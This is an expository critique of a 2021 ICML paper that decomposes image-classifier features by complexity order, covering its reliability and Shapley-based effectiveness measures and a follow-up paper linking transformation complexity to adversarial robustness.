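# Decomposing neural network features by complexity: the 2021 paper by Ren, Li, Liu and Zhang

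## Complexity order, or how many nonlinear layers a feature needs

A deep neural network that classifies images is a chain of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then usually applies a nonlinear function. In the networks discussed here, this function is nearly always the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. The vector that an intermediate layer outputs for an input image x is a *feature*, written f(x). Depth is useful only because of the nonlinear layers, because a chain of weighted sums with nothing in between is equivalent to a single weighted sum. Counting the nonlinear layers that a computation needs is therefore one natural way to measure its complexity.

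Theoretical work on the complexity of neural networks mostly concerns upper limits, such as the most complicated function that a network of a given depth could compute. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, set out to measure the complexity of what a trained network has learned. The four researchers, all at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their motivating case is a deep network applied to a linear regression problem. The architecture permits a very complicated function, but the task needs only a linear one, and you can't tell from the number of layers which of the two the network learned. Ren and colleagues therefore split the feature of a trained network (the *target network*) into additive parts and sort the parts by how many nonlinear layers each one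 needs. They can then examine each part separately, for instance to see whether other networks trained on the same task learn it too.

### Order as a distance between two networks

The word "order" comes from an earlier paper by the same lab. In *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) studied how much two networks trained for the same task have in common. Comparing the networks' features number by number doesn't show this, because shuffling a layer's units and rearranging the next layer's weights to match changes the feature without changing the network's answers.

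Liang and colleagues trained a small network, g_k, to compute network A's feature from network B's. The subscript k is the number of nonlinear layers in g_k, and the part of A's feature that g_k can reconstruct is the *k-order consistent feature*. At order 0, a linear map is enough, which is the strictest kind of agreement. At order 1, some of A's activations are not directly present in B's feature, and g_1 needs a nonlinear layer to predict them. They called k "just a rough approximation of the difficulty of prediction". On a bird-classification dataset, they used the method to compare AlexNet, an older network with 57% accuracy, with ResNet-34, which reached 73%. AlexNet's feature mainly encoded the birds' heads, and some of the torso patterns in ResNet-34's feature could not be recovered from it.

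The 2019 design put all the orders in a single network with parallel branches. The k-th branch passed through k nonlinear layers, and the reconstruction was the sum of the branch outputs. The training loss was the squared error plus a penalty, λ Σ p(k)², on the factors p(k) that scale the signal from the higher branches. Using a high-order branch increased the penalty, so training pushed as much content as possible into the low-order ones.

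### The definition and the procedure

The 2021 paper keeps the count of nonlinear layers but starts it from the input image instead of from another network's feature. A feature component has *complexity order* l if a network with l nonlinear layers can compute it from the input and a network with l − 1 cannot. Ren and colleagues then write the feature as a sum:

f(x) = c(1)(x) + c(2)(x) + … + c(L)(x) + Δf(x)

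Here c(l) is the component of order l, and Δf is a remainder whose order is higher than L.

This definition gives the complexity order of a given component but does not specify how to split f into components. There are infinitely many ways to do that, since one can subtract any simple function from f and call the rest complex. The split comes from *knowledge distillation*, which means training one network to imitate another.

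1. Fix the target network and choose the layer whose feature f(x) is to be analysed.
2. For each depth l, train a separate *disentangler net* Φ(l), with l nonlinear layers, to output f(x) when it receives the image x. The loss is the squared error ‖f(x) − Φ(l)(x)‖².
3. Treat Φ(l) as the sum of all components up to order l, so that the component of order l is the difference between two successive nets: c(l) = Φ(l) − Φ(l−1). The shallowest net supplies the first component whole.
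4. Put whatever the deepest net fails to reproduce into the remainder, Δf = f − Φ(L).
5. Compute the *significance* of each component, ρ(l) = Var[c(l)] / Var[f]. The variance of a vector here means its average squared distance from its own mean over the images.

Training a net for every depth would take a lot of compute, so Ren and colleagues trained six. Each is a residual network, in which shortcut connections carry signals past blocks of layers. It has three groups of m blocks, with 128, 256 and 512 channels respectively, and each block has one ReLU layer and one convolutional layer. Together with the layers that match the input and output sizes, this makes 3m + 1 ReLU layers. Setting m to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 gives depths of 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97. Their component c(13) is therefore Φ(13) − Φ(7) and combines orders 8 to 13, while c(97) covers orders 50 to 97. They decomposed features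 from VGG-16 and seven ResNets of 8 to 44 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and on two collections of bird and dog photographs. In most cases they analysed the output of the last convolutional layer.

They also visualized the components, using the most strongly activated channel in a middle layer of VGG-16. They report that the low-order components usually show the general shape of the object, and the high-order ones show finer detail and noise. This is a judgement by eye on a handful of images, though one would expect a shallow imitator to reproduce the coarse outline first.

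### Width changes the answer

The definition mentions the number of layers and nothing about how many units a layer may have. A small example shows that this matters. Let t be the tent map on the interval from 0 to 1, which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. A layer of two ReLU units computes it, because t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2). Apply t twice and the result is a zigzag with two peaks and four straight pieces. Two layers of two units compute the zigzag. One layer of two units cannot, since each unit contributes at most one bend and the zigzag has three. But one layer of four units can:

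t(t(x)) = 4ReLU(x) − 8ReLU(x − 1/4) + 8ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8ReLU(x − 3/4)

So the zigzag has order 2 among nets of width two and order 1 among nets of width four. Each further application of t doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications give 1,024. Ten layers of two units can compute that function with 20 units in total, while a single layer needs at least 1,023. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016), Arora, Basu and colleagues proved more generally that a net with one hidden layer needs at least p − 1 units to compute a function of one variable with p pieces, and that p units are always enough.

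When a network has many inputs, unlimited width makes even more of its depth unnecessary. Any function that a ReLU network computes is continuous and piecewise linear. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every such function of n inputs is a sum of terms, with plus or minus signs, each of which is the maximum of n + 1 linear expressions. One ReLU layer can take the maximum of two numbers, as a + ReLU(b − a). Pairing the numbers and keeping the larger of each pair, layer after layer, therefore finds the maximum of n + 1 numbers in log₂(n + 1) layers, rounded up, and all the terms can be computed in parallel. Arora and colleagues derived their bound on depth this way. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs, so the bound is 12 hidden layers.

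In 2021, Hertrich and others conjectured that no ReLU network could compute a maximum in fewer layers than the tournament. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, refuted this by writing the maximum of five numbers as half of a signed sum of nine terms, each computable in two layers where the tournament takes three. Their general bound gives 9 layers for CIFAR-10. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, then proved that two hidden layers can compute exactly what any ReLU network computes, whatever its depth or number of inputs. They give two proofs and a computer-checked version of one of them in the proof language Lean. Two is the minimum, since one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers exactly.

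Taken literally, with no limit on width, the 2021 definition therefore assigns no feature of a ReLU network an order above 2. The disentangler nets minimise squared error, so they only approximate their targets, and for approximation one hidden layer is enough. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) points out that one hidden layer of unlimited width can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region, and image data is bounded.

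Depth still matters in practice, because a net with few layers can need an impractical number of units. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit two-layer construction for the maximum of N numbers. With N = 3,073, the case that matters for CIFAR-10, the first layer has about 4.7 million units, and the formula for the second contains the factor 3³⁰⁷¹, a number of 1,466 digits. Smaller constructions may exist, but Arora and colleagues proved that for every k, some functions can be computed with k³ units by a net with k² hidden layers, but need at least ½k^(k+1) − 1 units in any net with k or fewer hidden layers. For k = 7, a net with 49 hidden layers needs only 343 units, while one with seven needs at least about 2.9 million. Both 7 and 49 are depths of disentangler nets.

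Complexity order is best treated as a property of a function and a width limit together, and in the experiments it also depends on the training procedure. A component labelled 49 is something that residual nets with 128 to 512 channels learned with 49 ReLU layers but not with 25. The label does not mean that computing the component requires more than 25 layers. A definition could include the width limit from the start. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, by Fel, Béthune and colleagues, later took a similar approach, with a complexity measure based on V-information, which counts only the information that a specified family of models can extract.

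Ren and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that if the target network has D nonlinear layers, its feature cannot have an order above D. In practice, a disentangler net with D layers does not learn all of f, so a good imitation needs a depth of D or more. The gap can be large. ResNet-8 has eight layers with weights, but its analysis runs to order 97, even though a component of order 13 cannot exist in that network under the definition.

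### What the significance score picks up

Even if one accepts the orders as relative to a width and a training method, ρ(l) has another problem. Each disentangler net is trained independently, on squared error alone, and nothing requires a deeper net to keep what a shallower one has learned.

Take two uncorrelated quantities u and v, each with variance 1, and let the target feature be f = 2u, with variance 4. Say the four-layer net has learned Φ(4) = u + v. It has half of the signal plus some irrelevant v, and its error, u − v, has variance 2, which is 50% of the variance of f. Now let the seven-layer net be one of these:

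| Φ(7) | Error, as a share of Var[f] | c(7) = Φ(7) − Φ(4) | ρ(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6u + 0.8v | 20% | 0.6u − 0.2v | 0.10 |
| 1.6u − 0.8v | 20% | 0.6u − 1.8v | 0.90 |

The two candidates imitate the target equally well, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer either. Yet the component of order 7 looks negligible with one candidate and like nearly the whole feature with the other. The nets in this example are not badly trained, at least in the sense that multiplying any of the three outputs by a constant would only increase its error. Under that condition, errors of 50% and 20% are compatible with any ρ(7) from 0.10 to 0.90, and the table shows the two ends of that range.

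The reason is that c(7) is the four-layer net's error minus the seven-layer net's error. If the deeper net removes part of the shallower net's error and leaves the rest unchanged, ρ(7) equals the drop in error, here 0.30. If the two errors are uncorrelated, their variances add and ρ(7) is 0.70. The scores also need not sum to the share of the feature that the nets reproduce: Φ(7) accounts for 80% of the variance in both rows, while ρ(4) + ρ(7) is 0.60 in one and 1.40 in the other. Liang and colleagues, who put all branches in one network in 2019, used a penalty that at least encouraged simple content to stay in the simple branches, but the 2021 loss has no such term.

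One could test how closely trained nets match the bad row by training two disentangler nets of the same depth from different starting weights and measuring the variance of the difference between their outputs. Any real higher-order component should have a variance above that level. The pictures of high-order components are noisy, as one would expect if part of c(l) were a difference between two nets' errors, but noise in the target would look the same.

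In a passage on limitations, Ren and colleagues say that ρ(l) measures a relative distribution over orders "instead of an accurate disentanglement of feature components". They argue that it still compares networks fairly, because they use the same set of disentangler nets for every target. Two experiments support their view.

In one experiment, Ren et al. varied the width of the disentangler nets by multiplying the number of channels by a factor r of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 or 2. The narrowest nets had 8, 16 and 32 channels in their three groups, and the widest had 256, 512 and 1,024. The distribution of ρ(l) over the orders was similar each time, which suggests that a shortage of channels is not what limits the shallow nets within this 32-fold range. But the experiment used only one target network, which was trained to imitate a random network rather than to classify pictures. The claim that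 the result "proves the trustworthiness of our method" would also require evidence that the split itself is right, which similar distributions at every width do not provide.

The other experiment varies the difficulty of the task, and is the closest the paper comes to a test with a known answer. Ren and colleagues built networks with random weights and 0, 2, 8, 26 or 80 ReLU layers, and trained a separate target network with 19 ReLU layers to reproduce the output of each. They called these tasks Task-0, Task-2 and so on. As expected, the targets trained on deeper random networks generally had more of their variance in high-order components.

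Experiment 1 tests ranking only. No target could hold a component of order above 19, whatever the depth of the random network it imitated, so the labels 25 and 49 cannot be literal here either. A target that is hard to imitate also leaves larger errors in the disentangler nets, and larger errors can by themselves raise ρ at high orders, as in the u and v example. Adding depth to a convolutional net also typically makes each output number depend on a larger patch of the image, and counting ReLU layers does not separate this effect from added nonlinearity. Experiment 1 supports a comparative reading, in which more weight at high orders means that a feature is harder for this family of nets to imitate.

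## Reliability, effectiveness and over-fitting of feature components

The significance of a component measures only how much it varies from image to image. A component can vary a lot and still be an accident of one training run, have no influence on the classification, or help only with images the network saw in training. Ren and colleagues therefore define three further measures. *Reliability* is agreement with other networks trained on the same task, and is calculated without using the correct answers. *Effectiveness* is how much a component lowers the loss on the training images, relative to its size. The *over-fitting ratio* is the share of that benefit that disappears on test images.

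### Reliability as agreement with two reference networks

The definition of reliability builds on the lab's 2019 work on knowledge consistency. If several networks learn the same thing from different starting weights, it is less likely to be noise. Ren and colleagues compare the target network with two reference networks, A and B, chosen for their high accuracy. Part of a feature counts as reliable if a linear map can turn it into the corresponding part of the feature in each of the other networks, and back. This is agreement at order 0 in the 2019 paper's terms.

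The extraction works as follows for a given depth l.

1. Build a shared trunk with l ReLU layers, and call its output ψ(x).
2. Attach three linear heads, g₁, g₂ and g₃, and train each to turn ψ(x) into the feature of one of the three networks. The loss is the sum of the three squared errors.
3. For each head, train a linear return map h that recovers ψ(x) from the head's output. If this works, any output can be turned into any other: apply h₂ to the second output to get ψ, then g₁ to get the first.
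4. Repeat the round trip ten times, starting each round from the average of the three reconstructions of ψ. The *cycle-consistency loss* adds up the squared differences between what enters each round trip and what comes back.
5. Take the output of the target's head as the reliable part, Φ(l),reli. Reliability is Var[Φ(l),reli] / Var[Φ(l)], where Φ(l) is the ordinary disentangler net, trained on the target alone.

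The repetition filters out any information that some of the heads lose. Suppose ψ contains a quantity p that all three return maps can recover and an uncorrelated quantity q that only two can. The third map's best estimate of q is q's average value, so one round leaves p intact and shrinks the variation in q to two-thirds of its original size, and ten rounds shrink it to less than 2%.

In practice, Ren and colleagues simplified the training by training the heads first, then fixing them and training the return maps one round at a time. They do not say whether the trunk could still change in this second stage. This matters because their formula for the reliable part is g(ψ(x)), the head's output before any round trip. If both trunk and heads were fixed by then, the cycle-consistency loss could not affect that output, and the score would only reflect how well a single trunk imitates three networks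 at once.

The ratio is also not strictly a share, since its numerator and denominator come from separately trained nets and it can exceed 1. It applies to the whole of Φ(l), so the reliability reported at order 25 covers all components up to order 25, not just c(25).

A feature can be reliable without being good. For example, if most aeroplanes in the training photographs have sky behind them, all three networks may learn to detect sky.

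### Reliability rises with more training data

In Experiment 2, Ren and colleagues trained ResNet-8, 14, 20, 32 and 44 on random samples of 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, for a total of 25 networks. Test accuracy was about 30% with 200 images and about 70% with 5,000, and the five architectures differed by at most about five percentage points at each sample size. They then decomposed the output of each network's last residual block.

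The distribution of significance over the orders hardly changed with the amount of training data, even though accuracy more than doubled. Networks trained on more images usually had somewhat more content at high orders. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues report the same result for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 trained on the bird and dog photographs. The distribution may depend mainly on the architecture, and decomposing an untrained ResNet would have been a useful check on that.

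Reliability, by contrast, was always higher in networks trained on many images than in those trained on few. Ren and colleagues plotted it only for depths 4, 7, 13 and 25, on axes marked from 0.4 to 0.6 for ResNet-8 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the deeper networks. They do not claim that reliability rises or falls from low orders to high ones.

Ren et al. conclude that more training data helps a network learn more reliable features. But the two reference networks were ResNet-44s trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 10 to 250 times as many as the target networks had. Reliability therefore means agreement with much better-trained networks, which should rise as a network improves at the task, whether or not its features become more stable between training runs. A test of stability would use reference networks trained on equally small samples. If two networks trained on 200 images agreed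 with each other as well as two trained on 5,000, the original result would reflect better features rather than more stable ones.

### Sharing out the loss with Shapley values

To compute the other two measures, Ren and colleagues divide the credit for a lower loss among components that act together. They use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its players, and treat the components as the players.

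To find the loss for a given set of components, add them to the remainder Δf, which always stays in place, and run the rest of the trained network on the sum. Suppose there are just two components, one simple and one complex, and the losses are these:

| Components added to Δf | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Simple only | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Complex only | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
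| Both | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If the simple component is added first, it lowers the training loss by 1.2, and the complex one then lowers it by another 0.6. If the complex component is added first, it lowers the loss by 0.4, and the simple one then lowers it by another 1.4. Each component's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 1.3 for the simple component and 0.5 for the complex one. The two values add up to the total drop of 1.8.

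With L components the formula is

φ(l) = Σ_S [ |S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L! ] · [ v(S ∪ {l}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other components and v(S) is minus the training loss with the components in S present. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of sequences in which exactly the members of S come before component l. Six components have only 64 subsets, so one can compute the values exactly. The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties:

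- The values add up to the total.
- Two players that always contribute equally receive equal values.
- A player whose contribution never depends on the others receives exactly that contribution.
- The values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each.

A component's effectiveness is its Shapley value for the training loss, divided by its standard deviation: φ_train(l) / √Var[c(l)]. If the simple component above has a standard deviation of 2 and the complex one 0.5, their effectiveness values are 0.65 and 1.0 respectively, so the complex component contributes less in total but more per unit of standard deviation.

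For the over-fitting ratio, Ren and colleagues calculate a second set of Shapley values, φ_overfit, using the gap between test and training loss instead of the training loss. In the example, the simple component contributes 0.15 to the final gap of 0.4, and the complex one contributes 0.25. The ratio, φ_overfit(l) / φ_train(l), is about 0.12 for the simple component and 0.50 for the complex one.

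There is a simpler way to read this ratio. Because Shapley values for sums of games add up, φ_overfit is the component's contribution to lowering the training loss minus its contribution to lowering the test loss, so

over-fitting ratio = 1 − φ_test(l) / φ_train(l)

A ratio of 0 means that the component helps as much on new images as on the training images. At 0.5, it helps half as much on new images, like the complex component in the example (0.25 against 0.5). At 1, it does not help on new images at all. Above 1, a component that lowers the training loss raises the test loss.

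A component with a ratio above 1 can still be useful on new images. It can increase the number of correct answers but raise the test loss by giving the remaining wrong answers higher probabilities, which cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, penalises heavily. A network that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The CIFAR-10 networks in the paper had test losses from 1.59 to 6.42, yet even the least accurate classified 29% of the test images correctly, almost three times the rate expected from guessing.

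### Effectiveness and over-fitting at different orders

Experiment 3 applies these two measures to the networks from Experiment 2. In shallow networks, such as ResNet-8 and ResNet-14, the simple components were much more effective than the complex ones. In deeper networks, components of medium order tended to be the most effective. In the published version, Ren and colleagues put the most effective order at about half the network's depth, but six disentangler nets can locate the peak only roughly. For a depth of 44, the halfway point is 22, which falls inside the component that covers orders 14 to 25.

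The definition of complexity order explains part of this pattern. Four of ResNet-8's six measured components have orders too high for such a shallow network, so they can only be corrections of the shallower nets' imitation errors and are likely to be less useful for classification. In ResNet-44, only the component that covers orders 50 to 97 has orders too high for the network.

Imitation errors also increase a component's variance and so lower its effectiveness. In the published version, Ren and colleagues reduced this problem somewhat by starting each deeper disentangler net from the weights of the next shallower one, which makes the deeper net more likely to keep what the shallower one had learned.

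Another bias favours the lowest order, because the shallowest net's output includes most of the feature's average value over the images. Restoring that average can lower the loss a lot, which raises the lowest-order component's Shapley value. Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct for this, because the standard deviation excludes the average. However, medium orders still scored highest in the deeper networks, so this bias cannot explain the whole pattern.

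Ren and colleagues found that simple components were usually more over-fitted in networks trained on few images than in networks trained on many. For high-order components, they found no clear pattern. These results compare training sets at a given order, so the paper does not show that complex features over-fit more than simple ones, although the noisy look of the high-order components might suggest it.

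Ren and colleagues suggest that the pattern is unclear because the complex components have low effectiveness. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because the ratio divides by the reduction in training loss, and when that reduction is small, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If a component lowers the training loss by 0.04 and widens the gap by 0.02, the ratio is 0.5. If the true reduction is 0.01, the ratio is 2. With one network for each combination of architecture and sample size, we can't tell how much of the variation at high orders comes from such errors.

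### A compressed network and a distilled one

In Experiment 5, Ren and colleagues used the measures to study two ways of shrinking a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. For the *compressed* network, they followed a method by Han, Mao and Dally (2015), removing weights and retraining the rest over many rounds, then storing the remaining weights at 8 or 5 bits each. For example, pruning shrank a ResNet-32 trained on 1,000 images by a factor of 5.88. For the *distilled* network, they trained a shallower network to reproduce the output of the original network's last residual block.

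Compression did not change the distribution over orders or the reliability of the components, but it made the simple components less effective and more over-fitted. The distilled network had more low-order content than the original. Its simple components were more effective, and its complex components were more reliable and less over-fitted. Ren and colleagues concluded that distillation helps networks learn more reliable features, "which prevented over-fitting".

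The experiment's design almost guarantees the increase in low-order content. The distilled network has seven ReLU layers, so by definition its feature cannot contain anything above order 7. It also has the same architecture as the seven-layer disentangler net and, like Φ(7), imitates the original network's feature, so its feature is in effect the low-order part of the original.

The higher reliability of the "complex components" needs a similar correction, because in a seven-layer network everything up to order 25 is the whole feature. The result could still be informative, since it suggests that the reference networks did not share most of the content lost in distillation.

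The effectiveness scores are hard to compare between networks because they depend on the scale of the feature. Multiplying a feature by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged but reduces effectiveness to a tenth. This doesn't affect comparisons within one network, since every component's score changes by the same factor. Compression, however, involved retraining, which can change the scale. The appendix lists 300 rounds of pruning with 20 epochs of retraining in each, plus 100 epochs at the end, where an epoch is one pass over the training images. That much extra training could also make the network more confident and so raise its over-fitting ratio, even without any pruning. A fair comparison would train the original network for 6,100 more epochs too.

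The test accuracies don't agree well with the over-fitting results either. All seven compressed networks for which Ren and colleagues report accuracies did better on test images than their originals, by 0.4 to 4 percentage points. The ResNet-32 trained on 1,000 images, for example, went from 46.71% to 49.86%. But for the distilled version of a ResNet-32 trained on 1,000 images, they report a 3.48% decrease in test accuracy, with no significant change in training accuracy. They give this as an example of how distillation usually deals with over-fitting, but a lower test accuracy at the same training accuracy normally means more over-fitting.

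"Decrease" may be a slip for "increase", since Ren et al. reported higher accuracy in another experiment, where they put seven-layer imitations into trained ResNets. Both statements could also be correct, because the over-fitting ratio depends on the loss, and a distilled network that is less confident can make more mistakes and still have a lower test loss.

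## Feature complexity, test accuracy and adversarial vulnerability

Ren and colleagues also claim a "strong connection" between the complexity of a network's feature and the network's performance. Two of their experiments are relevant to this claim. In Experiment 6, they predict test accuracy from the variances of the feature components. In Experiment 4, they replace a network's feature with a low-order imitation and measure the accuracy again. They list the connection among their main findings in the preprint's abstract but omit it from the published abstract, where they say only that the analysis "helps to improve the performance of DNNs".

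### Predicting accuracy from eight numbers

For Experiment 6, Ren and colleagues describe each network by eight numbers. They take the disentangler nets of depths 4, 7, 13 and 25 and split each net's output into the reliable part, which the two reference networks share, and the unreliable rest. Subtracting the same part at the next shallower depth gives the reliable and unreliable content that each step in depth adds. The eight numbers are the variances of these additions, each divided by the variance of the whole feature. A linear regression then predicts the accuracy:

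accuracy = α₁r₁ + … + α₄r₄ + β₁u₁ + … + β₄u₄ + b

Here rᵢ and uᵢ are the reliable and unreliable shares at the i-th depth. The regression has nine parameters to fit: eight weights and the constant b.

On CIFAR-10, they used the 25 networks from Experiment 2. They fitted the regression to 20 networks chosen at random, predicted the accuracy of the other five, and repeated this 1,000 times. The bird dataset (CUB-200) and the dog dataset (Stanford Dogs) had only 12 networks each: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16 at each of four training-set sizes. For each of these datasets, they fitted the regression to 11 networks and predicted the accuracy of the twelfth.

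The mean error was 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5.66 on the birds and 3.26 on the dogs. A similar regression for the test loss had a mean error of 0.49 on CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues compare these errors with the range of values. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, ranged from 28.73% to 72.83%, so an error of 2.73 percentage points looks small.

But the range is that wide mainly because some networks had 25 times as many training images as others. The appendix lists every network's accuracy, so we can test how well training set size predicts accuracy without any measure of complexity. The simplest method is to predict each network's accuracy as the mean of the other networks trained on the same number of images. For the ResNet-32 trained on 5,000 images, the other four networks trained on that many images average 69.3%. Its actual accuracy was 72.8%, so the error is 3.5 points. The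 table gives the mean errors in percentage points for this method and for a cruder one, which predicts the mean of all the other networks on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Networks | Guess: mean of all others | Regression on eight numbers | Guess: mean of others with equally many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 12.0 | 2.73 | 1.31 |
| CUB-200 | 12 | 8.8 | 5.66 | 2.45 |
| Stanford Dogs | 12 | 8.4 | 3.26 | 2.51 |

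The regression is much better than the crude guess, so the eight numbers do carry information about accuracy. But training-set size alone does better on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 and the birds its error is less than half as large. (Holding out five CIFAR-10 networks at a time, as Ren and colleagues did, would leave slightly fewer networks to average, but this would change the 1.31 very little.)

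The eight numbers probably predict accuracy because they reflect the size of the training set. In Experiment 2, reliability rose with the number of training images, while the distribution over complexity orders barely changed and so can't explain much of the rise in accuracy. Most of the predictive power therefore likely comes from the split into reliable and unreliable parts. A regression on the four plain significance scores, without the split, would show what complexity contributes by itself. Another test would be to predict which of several networks trained on the same number of images is the most accurate. On CIFAR-10, those networks differ in accuracy by about five points at most, so a mean error of 2.73 is probably too large to rank them reliably.

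Another weakness of the bird and dog results is that the regression fits nine parameters to only eleven data points, so it will fit random variation in the sample along with any real pattern.

Ren and colleagues also applied the regression to the seven compressed networks from the previous section. Its mean error was 2.7 points, which they call relatively small. But compression had changed the real accuracies by only 2.0 points on average, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. For two networks, the regression predicted a lower accuracy than the original network's, although compression had raised it. The largest error was for a ResNet-32 trained on 500 images, with a predicted accuracy of 45.23% and a real accuracy of 38.35%. The test was an odd choice anyway, because Experiment 5 had found that compression changes neither the distribution over orders nor the reliability,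 which are the regression's only inputs.

### Replacing a feature with its low-order part

Experiment 4 is more direct because it changes the feature instead of looking for correlations. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues replaced f(x) with Φ(7)(x), the output of the seven-layer disentangler net, and left the later layers unchanged. Test accuracy rose, and they plot the gains for five ResNets and for training sets of 200 to 50,000 images, on an axis from 0 to 5 percentage points.

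The high-order components may be mostly noise, in which case the network is better off without them. Imitation could also help by itself. Φ(7) is a second network fitted to the first one's output, and such a fit tends to capture patterns that many images share and miss those that affect only a few. Distillation would then act as regularisation, meaning that it limits over-fitting, and a deeper imitator might help just as much. The images used for the imitation also matter, because a disentangler net needs no labels and can learn from images that the target network never saw.

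Putting Φ(25) or Φ(49) into the same networks would separate the two explanations. If the gain comes from removing complex components, it should shrink as these deeper nets restore them. Ren and colleagues report this experiment only for depth 7. Their plot includes ResNet-8, whose seven ReLU layers rule out any content above order 7, so any gain for that network must come from the imitation itself.

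### Transformation complexity

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, chosen to make a network misclassify it. The preprint on feature components reports no experiments with these perturbations, and the abstract of the published version mentions none. The lab's claim that simpler networks are less vulnerable to them comes from a paper presented at ICML a year later and is based on a different measure of complexity.

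Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs*, start from the on/off states of the ReLU units. A unit is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on for a given image, the whole network up to its final scores reduces to one linear map:

z = Wx + b, with W = W_{L+1} σ_L W_L … σ₁ W₁

The subscripted W's are the layers' weights, and each σ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that shows which units are on. Images with different on/off patterns can pass through different linear maps. *Transformation complexity*, H(Σ), is the entropy of these patterns over all inputs. If every image produces the same pattern, the network is linear on those images and H(Σ) is 0. If the images divide equally among four patterns, H(Σ) is 2 bits.

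The zigzag function from the first section shows how H(Σ) differs from complexity order. The function's order is 2 or 1, depending on the permitted width. But H(Σ) is 2 bits in both the two-layer and the one-layer network that compute it, because both divide the interval from 0 to 1 into four equal stretches, each with its own pattern. H(Σ) can still differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, adding two units that bend at a new point and cancel each other out would raise H(Σ) without changing the output.

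Ren and colleagues call their measure, H(Σ), "a more purified metric for a DNN's representation than the feature complexity". They reason that the numbers in a feature vary both because the network applies different linear maps to different images and because the images themselves vary, and that the on/off patterns are closer to the first source of variation. In that passage, they compare H(Σ) with measures of the information in a network's activations. They don't test it against the 2021 paper's complexity orders.

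The two measures behave differently on hard tasks. In the 2021 experiments, target networks that imitated deeper random networks generally had more high-order content. In 2022, Ren and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using random networks with 0 to 31 ReLU layers and targets with 6 to 24. In targets with shortcut connections, H(Σ) rose with the depth of the random network, then levelled off and began to fall. In targets without shortcuts, shallow networks usually had a higher H(Σ) than deep ones on the hardest tasks. A low H(Σ) can therefore also mean that a network failed to learn a difficult task.

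### Training for low complexity

Unlike the complexity order, H(Σ) can go straight into the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ Σ_l H(Σ_l)

The sum runs over layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty requires two approximations. The probability of each on/off pattern is unknown, so Ren and colleagues train a second network alongside the first to estimate it. The switch from off to on has no useful gradient, so they replace the ReLU with a smooth function of nearly the same shape. With the penalty, each training epoch took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

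Ren et al. applied the penalty to the last four ReLU layers of several networks, on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of Tiny ImageNet. As λ increased, H(Σ) usually fell, along with the gap between test and training loss. In a set of fully connected networks with shortcuts, the test loss also dropped markedly. This is better evidence than Experiment 6 because the networks have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the penalty. The correlation between complexity and the loss gap was clear mainly where complexity was high. Since the results are losses, part of the improvement could come from less confident predictions rather than more correct ones.

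To measure robustness, Ren and colleagues trained six networks from different starting weights for each architecture and each value of λ. They used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes an image in many small steps, to search for the smallest perturbation of each image that achieved a fixed effect. The perturbations were usually larger for networks with low H(Σ).

The fixed effect they chose makes this result hard to interpret. The attack had to raise the score of a wrong class about 40 units above the score of the right one. These scores are exponents, so a lead of 40 corresponds to odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1, far more than is needed to flip the answer. Halving the weights and constants of a network's last layer would change neither its answers nor the smallest perturbation that flips each one, but the attack would then need a perturbation that previously produced a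 lead of 80. The network would look more robust on this measure even though it was just as easy to fool. A penalty that makes a network less confident could have the same effect, and the smaller loss gaps suggest that this penalty might. Measuring the smallest perturbation that changes the answer would avoid this problem.

Their second piece of evidence doesn't depend on this threshold. *Adversarial training* makes networks more robust by training them on perturbed images, and Ren and colleagues compared H(Σ) in normally and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much higher or lower H(Σ) was after adversarial training:

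| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-44 | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | −23% | −8% | −59% | −30% |
| Layer 2 | −26% | −23% | −38% | −84% |
| Layer 3 | −1.5% | −0.5% | +6.8% | −0.2% |

H(Σ) is lower after adversarial training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, the exception being layer 3 of ResNet-44. The differences are large in most comparisons of the first two layers and slight in the third. For LeNet's third layer, the measure could not show a large difference. Ren and colleagues estimate H(Σ) from 2,000 images, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 2,000, or 10.966. The normally trained LeNet is exactly at this limit, meaning that practically every image had a unique pattern.

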